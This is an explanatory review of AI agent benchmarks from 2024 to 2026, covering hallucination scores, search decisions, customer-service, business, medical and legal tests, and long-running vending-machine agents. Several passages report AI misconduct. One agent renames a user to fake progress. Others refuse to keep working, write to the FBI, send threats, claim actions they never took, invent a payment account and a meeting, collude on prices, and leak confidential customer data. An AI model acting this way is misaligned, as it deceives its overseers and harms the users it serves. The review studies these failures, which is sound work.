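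The 2026 rows below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood at the start of November. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Some figures are calculated from the published ones and rounded. The last column shows what the score would be with a penalty of 3.

| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partly right or not attempted (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score | Score with penalty of 3 |
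|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model. It gave far fewer wrong answers than the leaders of 2025, but mostly because it answered more questions correctly. On the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but usually declined when it would have been wrong, which would matter in a job where mistakes have serious consequences.

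A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question. The net score avoids this problem because a model that never answers gets zero.

Models probably did not do well just by memorising the published questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between public and private questions. The test also partly meets Kalai and colleagues' demand to change the main rankings, because in September it was one of ten tests in the company's overall index of model intelligence.

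### When a look-up is worth its cost

A chatbot without tools can only answer or abstain. An agent can also search, or ask the user. The threshold rule extends to this choice. Let $p$ be the chance of being right from memory, $q$ the chance after a look-up, and $c$ the cost of the look-up in time and money, measured in the same points as before. The expected scores are

$$\text{answer now: } p - (1-p)L \qquad \text{look up, then answer: } q - (1-q)L - c.$$

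Subtracting one from the other, and using $L = t/(1-t)$, shows that the look-up beats answering from memory when

$$q - p > c(1-t).$$

Its expected score must also be above zero, the score for abstaining. These illustrative cases for the airline agent use a threshold of 0.75 and deduct 0.1 points per look-up.

| What the agent needs to know | $p$ | $q$ | Answer now | Look up | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
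| The capital of France | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | Answer |
| A common baggage rule | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Look up |
| This airline's refund rule | 0.30 | 0.95 | −1.80 | 0.70 | Look up |
| Whether the customer would cancel without a refund | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.10 | Ask her |

In the last case, searching can't improve the agent's chances because no database contains the customer's wishes, but asking the customer can. Agents that fill in a missing date instead of asking make the same mistake. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the look-up has to raise the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, but with the penalty set by a threshold of 0.75, 2.5 points are enough. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore make an agent search too little as well as guess too much.

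The agent has to estimate $p$ to use any of this. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit agents because they can hand questions they can't answer to a tool.

### Searching too little and too much

Under-search means that an agent answers without a search it needed, and over-search means that it searches for something it already knew. *Search Wisely* (2025) measures both one step at a time. To test for over-search, the researchers keep the agent's text up to the point where it searched, then make it answer from its own knowledge to see whether it needed the search. For steps without a search, they compare the agent's answer with that of a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and count a wrong answer as under-search.

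That second count can include mistakes that no search would have prevented. *MetaRAG* (2026), a method for training search agents, defines under-search more narrowly. A language model reads the question, the evidence, the agent's reasoning and the correct answer, and records under-search only if the agent should have searched again. If the evidence was sufficient and the agent misread it, the error doesn't count as under-search. The researchers also ask the agent, partway through a task, whether it knows enough to answer, to compare its stated belief with what it does next.

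*AdaSearch* (2025) includes a check on whether the agent assessed its own knowledge before searching. An agent that searches straight away fails this check, even if the search was useful.

Commercial models differ widely in how often they search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five of them on 400 multiple-choice questions, some about widely known facts and others about news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for more than 90 per cent of the news questions and only 1 per cent of the others. Mistral Small searched for just 20 per cent of the news questions and often abstained instead. A model can therefore recognise that it does not know an answer and still not search for it.

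These questions were probably easier to sort than most. Recent news is clearly outside what a model knows and common knowledge is clearly within it, whereas an airline's refund rule looks like something a model might know. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also caution that they measured when particular products trigger a search, which is not strictly the same as measuring a model's knowledge of itself.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compares products on 1,000 user prompts. GPT searched for 14 per cent of them and Claude for 83 per cent. If both are judged by the same standard of cost and accuracy, at least one must have made many poor decisions, but it is impossible to tell which without knowing how many of the prompts needed a search. In the same study's records of real conversations, the share of prompts that led to a search rose steadily on every platform.

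## Agents tested in law, medicine, business and customer service, 2024–2026

Agents that work in law, medicine, business or customer service constantly need specialised knowledge, such as an airline's refund rule. Tests in these fields show that agents often lack this knowledge, and that they still make many mistakes when it is in the prompt.

### What makes a field specialised

A field counts as specialised for an agent if the work depends on things the model is unlikely to have learned in training. Retrieval, which adds search results to the prompt, can supply only some of them.

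| What the work depends on | Example | Can retrieval supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare public facts | The time limit for appealing a civil judgment in China | Yes, if the search finds the right text |
| Private rules | A bank's procedure for replacing a stolen card | Yes, if someone wrote the rule down and the agent has access to it |
| Field-specific tools | The request format of a hospital's record system | The names and formats, but not practice in using them |
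| Conventions that experts leave unsaid | Not giving one customer another customer's phone number | Rarely, because there may be no document to find |

Unspoken conventions are the hardest information to give an agent. Even if a document describes a convention, the agent will look for that document only if something suggests that a convention applies.

Retrieving a rule also doesn't ensure that the model applies it correctly. A final score doesn't show whether the agent lacked the knowledge or used it badly. The best evidence comes from running the same tasks with and without the knowledge, which only a few tests do.

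### Customer service

A service desk gets the same kinds of request over and over, so an agent that usually succeeds may still fail many customers. Yao and colleagues, who built the τ-bench airline and shop simulations, therefore introduced a measure called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate is

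$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain only successes, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over tasks.

If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8) is $0.9^8$, or about 43 per cent. But real tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has both an average and a pass^8 of 90 per cent. Comparing pass^k with the average therefore shows whether failures are scattered or concentrated in certain tasks. Concentrated failures are easier to manage because a company can pass those requests to a human.

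GPT-4o, the best model when τ-bench came out in 2024, completed 61.2 per cent of the shop tasks and 35.2 per cent of the airline tasks. If every shop task had been equally hard, its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, would have been about 2 per cent. It was just under 25 per cent, so GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and much less so on others.

Yao and colleagues read 40 failed shop runs. Four failed because of mistakes in the test's instructions to the simulated customer. Of the other 36, 55 per cent involved a wrong argument or wrong information. In one, a customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably one that ran on mains power, and the agent chose the wrong one from the stock list. Another 25 per cent involved a wrong decision about the shop's rules. For example, an agent exchanged one item straight away and then could not exchange the second, because the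 rules allow only one exchange per order. In the remaining 19 per cent, the agent did only part of what the customer wanted.

In all of these runs, the prompt contained the shop's rules and the agent could look up the stock, so most of the failures were failures to use available knowledge. GPT-4o also made an average of 0.46 calls per task with an invented user, product, order or item ID.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have their own tools. The agent may have to talk a customer through turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. At launch, GPT-4.1 completed 34 per cent of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 per cent. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher when the agent controlled the phone directly. The agent had the same technical knowledge in both versions, so much of the difficulty came from guiding the customer.

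Both launch scores are out of date, and the older tasks had faults. Barres and colleagues found a 40 per cent error rate in the simulated customers of the original shop test, including 12 per cent with critical errors. In the telephone test, these rates were 16 and 6 per cent. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the latest release includes more than 75 fixes to the original 165 airline and shop tasks. Scores from before and after the fixes can't be compared directly.

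In τ-bench, the whole rule book fits in the prompt, but a real company may have hundreds of documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated bank whose rules, product details and procedures fill 698 documents. A task requires about 19 of them on average. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find a tool's name there before calling it. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze her card, but given her recent transactions, the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it.

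The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 per cent of the 97 tasks. No agent had a pass^4 above 13.4 per cent. When Shi and colleagues put the documents needed for each task in the prompt, so the agent no longer had to search for them, the best score was still only 39.7 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.5.

Searching was therefore an obstacle, but about 60 per cent of the tasks still failed even when agents did not have to search. Context rot is unlikely to be the main reason, because 19 documents of average length come to only about 5,000 tokens. Shi and colleagues point to the difficulty of combining rules from several documents with a database that changes during the conversation. Faulty tasks are also a less likely explanation than in the older tests, because two people who had not written the tasks checked each one. Models released since March 2026 may do better.

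### Business

Office work involves private information, and tools and customs that differ between companies. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel. The agent can use a browser, a command line and the company's internal websites, and it can message colleagues played by a language model.

Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. Programs check most of them by examining files, websites and messages, and a language model judges the rest. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, but it can also earn partial credit:

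$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}},$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. An agent with three of four points scores 0.375, so near misses count for fairly little.

The best model completed 24.0 per cent of the tasks with an older version of the scaffold. With a newer version, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3 per cent and scored 39.3 per cent with partial credit. Both results are from 2025 or earlier.

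In one run, the agent had to ask a particular person a question but could not find them in the company's chat program, so it changed another user's name to that person's name. The renaming worked, but it made the company's records false, and the agent still hadn't reached the right person. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating a fake shortcut around the hard part of a task. The agent could have reported that it lacked the information to continue.

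In another run, the agent asked a colleague called Alex whom to introduce itself to next, and Alex suggested Chen Xinyi from the frontend team. A human would have understood this as a cue to contact her, but the agent treated the task as finished.

Models did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because training data contains plenty of public code, while office records are usually private. But the office tasks also involved awkward websites, and in many of these tasks one of the two scaffolds could not close a welcome message that blocked the page. The gap may therefore reflect trouble with the tools as much as missing knowledge.

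*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on customer and sales records. The researchers, all at the software company Salesforce, filled two simulated companies with customer and sales data, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers. They wrote 100 requests per company for each of 19 tasks, such as finding an invalid price quote or sending a complaint to the right queue. The agent sometimes gets all the details of a request at once and sometimes has to ask for them. Software compares the agent's answer with the correct one, by exact match for a record ID and by shared words for longer text.

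The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, at the company that sells to businesses.

| Tasks completed (%) | All details at the start | Details released gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Following a set procedure | 83.0 | 54.5 |
| Database queries and arithmetic | 57.6 | 38.3 |
| Checking against company policy | 41.0 | 27.0 |
| Finding and interpreting text | 34.7 | 20.7 |
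| **Average** | **54.1** | **35.1** |

At the consumer company, the average fell from 58.3 to 30.0 per cent. Huang and colleagues' headline figures of 58 and 35 per cent each use the company with the higher average, so they understate the drop at the consumer company.

They also examined 20 failed runs in which the details came out gradually. In nine, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed. The simulated customer was at fault in only one.

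Other requests sought confidential information, such as another customer's email address, internal sales figures or an unpublished pricing strategy, and the agent was supposed to refuse them. With the ordinary prompt, the nine models refused between 0 and 2.9 per cent of these requests. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information, refusals rose to 24.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 per cent for GPT-4o mini, the highest figure. With the instruction, Gemini's score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8 to 33.1 per cent. The instruction usually had less effect in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini refused only 47.9 per cent of the requests.

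The near-zero results are less serious than they look. Whether an agent should reveal an internal sales figure depends on who is asking, and its normal work included answering such questions for staff. But a person would hardly need a written rule to withhold another customer's phone number, and most models still answered most of the sensitive requests after they were given the rule.

### Medicine

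Older medical tests mostly consist of exam questions. An agent in a hospital would also have to find a patient's results and place orders in the record system. *MedAgentBench* (2025) tests this with 300 tasks written by clinicians, in a simulated system with more than 700,000 records on 100 patients. The agent must use FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, which has separate types of request for reading and changing data. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports that *MedAgentBench* allows at most eight rounds per task. According to *ClinEnv* (2026), grading depends on the state of the database after the agent has acted.

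MedAgentBench tested 12 models, all now old, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Most did reasonably well overall, but their results varied widely between types of task, and none was reliable enough for unsupervised use.

The grading detects a wrong order but not its cause. Suppose an agent has to check a patient's potassium level and order a replacement dose. It may order the wrong amount because it doesn't know the dosing rule, misreads an instruction, or takes the wrong test result from the record, and the database would look the same in each case.

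A second version of the test's agent, which gives a hint about the causes, has a better prompt, tools for calculation and formatting, and a memory that adds an instruction after each failure. These added instructions can supply unwritten conventions, much as a doctor does when correcting a new colleague. But they also make scores harder to interpret. According to *PhysicianBench* (2026), the test's 300 tasks come from only ten templates, with about 30 similar tasks per template. A correction after one failure could therefore help with many other tasks, and the improvement might not carry over to other kinds of work.

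PhysicianBench is a newer test of agents in a record system, and also counts the medical specialties a test covers. In ClinEnv, the work spans several stages of a patient's care.

### Law

A lawyer's answer, sources and reasoning all have to be right. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) checks all three in 3,414 questions on Chinese law. It sorts errors into two layers, mistakes about the law and mistakes in how the agent works, which are divided into seven groups and 27 types.

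| Layer | Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Sources | 4 | The agent cites Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles |
| Law | Legal concepts | 6 | The agent calls a contract voidable when it is void |
| Law | Court procedure | 5 | The agent gives 10 days for a civil appeal instead of 15 |
| Law | Application to the facts | 4 | The agent writes that a couple divorced by agreement, which the case never mentions |
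| Agent | Planning and reasoning | 5 | The agent settles on a criminal charge before it has read all the facts |
| Agent | Memory | 1 | The agent misremembers a name or sum of money from earlier in the conversation |
| Agent | Tools and results | 2 | The agent reads a case date of 2018 as 2008 |

Zhou and colleagues use "hallucination" as broadly as Lin and colleagues define it, applying it to all 27 types. Only a few of these types are hallucinated actions in the narrower sense.

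For each question, a language model wrote a checklist of possible legal errors and legal experts corrected it. A judge model reads the whole trajectory, including tool calls and their results, and marks which of these errors occurred. The table shows the share of runs with at least one error. LawThinker is a scaffold for legal work with a separate stage that checks what the agent has found.

| Runs with at least one error (%) | Any error | Error about the law | Error in how the agent worked |
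|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with ReAct | 89.0 | 87.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with ReAct | 90.9 | 90.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with LawThinker | 90.9 | 90.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with ReAct | 95.7 | 94.4 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with LawThinker | 98.7 | 94.4 | 93.1 |

The scaffold made little difference to errors about the law. LawThinker reduced GPT-5.4's process errors but increased those of the much smaller Qwen model, possibly because that model handled the extra stage poorly. Nearly all runs that analysed a court decision contained an error about the law, compared with 82 per cent of runs that answered legal-knowledge questions.

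Agents often made errors on the way to a correct answer, which an accuracy score would not show. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68 per cent of the runs with the right answer contained a legal error, and 37 per cent contained an error in how the agent worked.

These rates almost certainly overstate how often agents go wrong in ordinary legal work, so comparisons between systems are safer to rely on than the rates themselves. Zhou and colleagues kept a fixed-answer question only if six other models had failed it in all 24 attempts. A measure of "at least one error" is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which agreed with human experts on 86.9 per cent of the decisions they checked. If all 19 types of legal error applied to a flawless run, and the judge had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting each one, the run would have a $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62 per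 cent, chance of appearing to contain an error.

Missing knowledge should have been a smaller problem here than in a closed-book exam. Except for one family of models trained to search on their own, the agents had 14 tools, including a search of Chinese statutes, a lookup for the exact text of an article, and a web search. An agent that invents Article 1300 could check it with one call. But looking up the text won't prevent an agent from applying a rule to the wrong facts.

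Errors also tended to occur together. Mistakes about deadlines and mistakes about appeals appeared in the same run 2.8 times as often as they would by chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest a common cause, such as a poor grasp of procedure. Some cases may involve more procedure than others, which would produce the same pattern.

The test contributes little on memory decay, because the researchers removed the agents' memory tools and most questions don't need a long conversation.

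### Missing instructions or missing knowledge

A sceptic might object that these tests mostly measure missing instructions. Nobody expects a new employee to guess an airline's baggage rules, and a company that wants to keep its prices secret can say so in the prompt. On this view, the failures are due to careless developers and are weak evidence about the model.

The objection predicts that most failures will disappear once the agent has the instructions. Three of the tests allow a check.

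| What the researchers supplied | Success without it (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline rules, GPT-4o | 10.8 | 33.2 |
| Shop rules, GPT-4o | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| The right bank documents instead of a search, best agent each time | 25.5 | 39.7 |
| An instruction to protect confidential information, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 | 24.2 |

The instructions helped in every case, so the objection is partly right, but in every row more failures remained than the instructions prevented. The airline and shop figures come from the 2024 τ-bench runs with and without the written policy, and some of the remaining failures were probably due to faulty tasks or simulated customers. The bank test, which is newer and more carefully checked, had a similar result.

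The tests therefore measure how agents use knowledge better than they measure how much knowledge agents have. A high score would show that an agent can follow the rules it is given, but not that it would notice a missing rule and abstain.

The objection also depends on developers knowing which instructions are missing, but they can hardly list every unspoken convention in advance or know what a particular customer will leave out of her request. In the nine CRMArena-Pro runs that failed for lack of information, developers could not have put the missing details in the prompt, but the agent could have asked for them.

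## Agents left to run for a long time, 2025–2026

In 2025 researchers began to leave agents running for much longer than in tests like τ-bench, which end when the agent has dealt with one customer. In a longer task, such as running a shop for months, a mistake in the first week can still cost money in the tenth. The agents often did well for a while and then broke down, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

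### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to manage. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and tells a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the season, the weather and the day of the week.

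A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

No single step is difficult. But most runs use about 25 million tokens, and the model receives only the latest 30,000 as input. It has a notepad and two databases for anything older. Each model made five runs, and one person did the same job for comparison.

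| | Average net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped (average) | Day the 30,000 tokens were full (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Never | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
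| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet easily beat the human on average over five runs, but it sold nothing in one of them. The average doesn't show this risk to a shop owner, who gets only one run.

Most of the breakdowns began with a delivery. The supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to fill the machine. The goods often came later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent usually treated the error as a crisis, when it could have waited or checked the stock again the next day.

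In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared that the business had failed and was closed, although the simulation has no way to close it. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the agent wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime and refused to keep working. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent a series of legal threats, the last of which gave the supplier one second to respond. o3-mini's worst run failed silently through hallucinated actions. For about 1,300 messages, the agent wrote that it was moving on to the next day but never made the tool call. Agents rarely recovered, but one running on Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually checked the date of an old delivery email and started selling again.

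### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the breakdowns came when the context was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the 30,000-token context filled up was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full. Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini agents 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and the agents with more history did worse. They conclude that the growing prompt can't be the only cause of the breakdowns.

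That conclusion is sound, but the data don't support the abstract's further suggestion that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits". Once the prompt reaches 30,000 tokens, it stops growing because the scaffold drops the oldest messages. Seven of the nine models stopped making sales after that point, three of them only two to six days later, so some agents may have failed because they had lost information. The transcripts are better evidence against that explanation, because the breakdowns usually began with a delivery date that the agent had read and misunderstood.

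### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, then tried the idea with real customers. In early 2025, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff called it Claudius. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat program.

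The shop lost money. According to Particle News, Claudius mispriced goods, sold tungsten cubes at a loss and made up an account on Venmo, a payment service. The Venmo account is a clear example of an invented value, which software could have prevented by inserting the shop's real account details itself.

On 1 April, Claudius insisted that it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent panicked messages to the office's security staff. It dropped the claim when it worked out the date. Its notes then described a meeting in which security staff said that it had all been an April Fool's joke. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* reports that no such meeting took place, but that Claudius repeated the story to employees. Anthropic said that it would not draw conclusions about the future economy from one example.

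In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent software for keeping customer records and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The business became profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, but people could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal mistakes. Anthropic says that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remains wide. Because the tools and set-up changed along with the models, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. In a separate trial at a newspaper's office, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The agent running the kiosk bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and Futurism reports that the kiosk ended in financial ruin.

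### The newest results

*Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. Its main score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another version, several agents compete, each with its own machine.

In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

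This is a large improvement on the run in which an agent wrote to the FBI. However, Andon Labs has estimated that an agent with no competitors could earn about $63,000 in a year with a good strategy, so the newer agents may well be staying coherent without being especially good at business. The final balance alone can't distinguish coherence from business skill. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending-machine simulation, also criticizes judging agents only by their final results.

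### Small errors multiply

The simplest explanation for breakdowns in long runs is that more steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake. This doesn't assume any weakness specific to long runs. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, chance of completing 100 steps.

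Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives the number of steps $H$ that an agent can complete with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces the formula and uses it to make an optimistic point. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

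The formula assumes that errors are independent, that $p$ stays the same, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents repair some mistakes. A coding agent that sees a failed test can try again, and the late delivery in Vending-Bench would have done no harm if the agent had waited.

### METR's time horizons and Ord's half-life

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, because the steps of a real task are hard to define. It runs an agent on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can keep running.

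In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, 59 minutes. In 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. That is at least four doublings in little over a year, while the earlier trend of one doubling every seven months would have produced about two. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks take people that long, so a slightly different selection could change the estimate by many hours.

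Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $T_{50}$ is the 50 per cent horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The rule also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. For 80 per cent,

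$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322.$$

The horizon for a 99 per cent success rate would be only about a seventieth of $T_{50}$. This matters to anyone who wants to use an agent unsupervised, since an airline, for example, could not use one that succeeds only half the time.

METR's figures for three models allow a check.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, Ord's rule | 80% horizon, METR | Ratio of METR's figures |
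|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | At most 0.19 |

Ord considered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result close enough, given the noise in the data. The two later models fit badly because their 80 per cent horizons are much shorter than the rule predicts. This means they fail more often than it predicts on tasks well within their 50 per cent horizons.

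### What varied difficulty does to the comparison

Ord's rule could still hold for each task, because tasks that take a person the same amount of time differ in difficulty, and averaging over them changes the shape of the curve.

Take an agent with a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is

$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2^{-t/1} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2^{-t/20},$$

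with $t$ in hours. This falls to 80 per cent at about 41 minutes and to 50 per cent at about 3 hours 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the ratio is well below 0.322. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones.

Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote in 2025, but in February 2026 he still gave up the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, in which $k = 1$ means a constant failure rate and $k < 1$ a falling one. Every model had a $k$ below 1, mostly around 0.6, while people had about 0.37. Ord took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. With $k = 0.6$, the predicted ratio drops to 0.15, between the figures for Opus 4.5 and Mythos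 Preview.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support that reading. METR's curve has the form $S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^\beta)$, where $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon. When $\beta$ is 1 or less (equivalently, when the ratio is 0.25 or less), a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly this curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates. The ratios for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview therefore rule out a single constant failure rate shared by all tasks, but they don't show whether agents get better or worse as they work through a task.

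Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, the chance of completing the task twice in a row equals the chance of completing one task of twice the length. If the rate rises during the task, two successes in a row are more likely than one success on the longer task. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling rate in any model. For all five leading models in the original data, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, the finding depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take.

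The paper is a preprint by one author, and the test depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as that repeated runs of a task are independent. Even if they hold, a "rising" rate could mean either that the agent goes wrong more often the longer it works, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* drops the chain of steps and treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. In the simplest version, the chance of success is $h/(h+t)$, where $h$ is the agent's 50 per cent horizon and $t$ is the task's length. This makes the 80 per cent horizon a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than Ord's rule does, but neither fits Opus 4.5.

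### Errors that lead to more errors

Testing whether agents get worse as they go along requires running the same task at different lengths. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly matter. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "table" (23) and the second is "river" (−8), the right answers are 23 and then 15.

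All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been at most 95.5 per cent per turn, but its accuracy on the first turn was well above that, so its error rate was rising.

The longer prompt or the model's own mistakes could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with their own, making some histories entirely correct and giving others a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, so that the length stayed the same and only the share of errors varied.

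With a correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers put into the history, the more mistakes every model made, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a model trained to continue text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the prompt helped.

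The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewarded right answers, and their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, either of which could explain the result.

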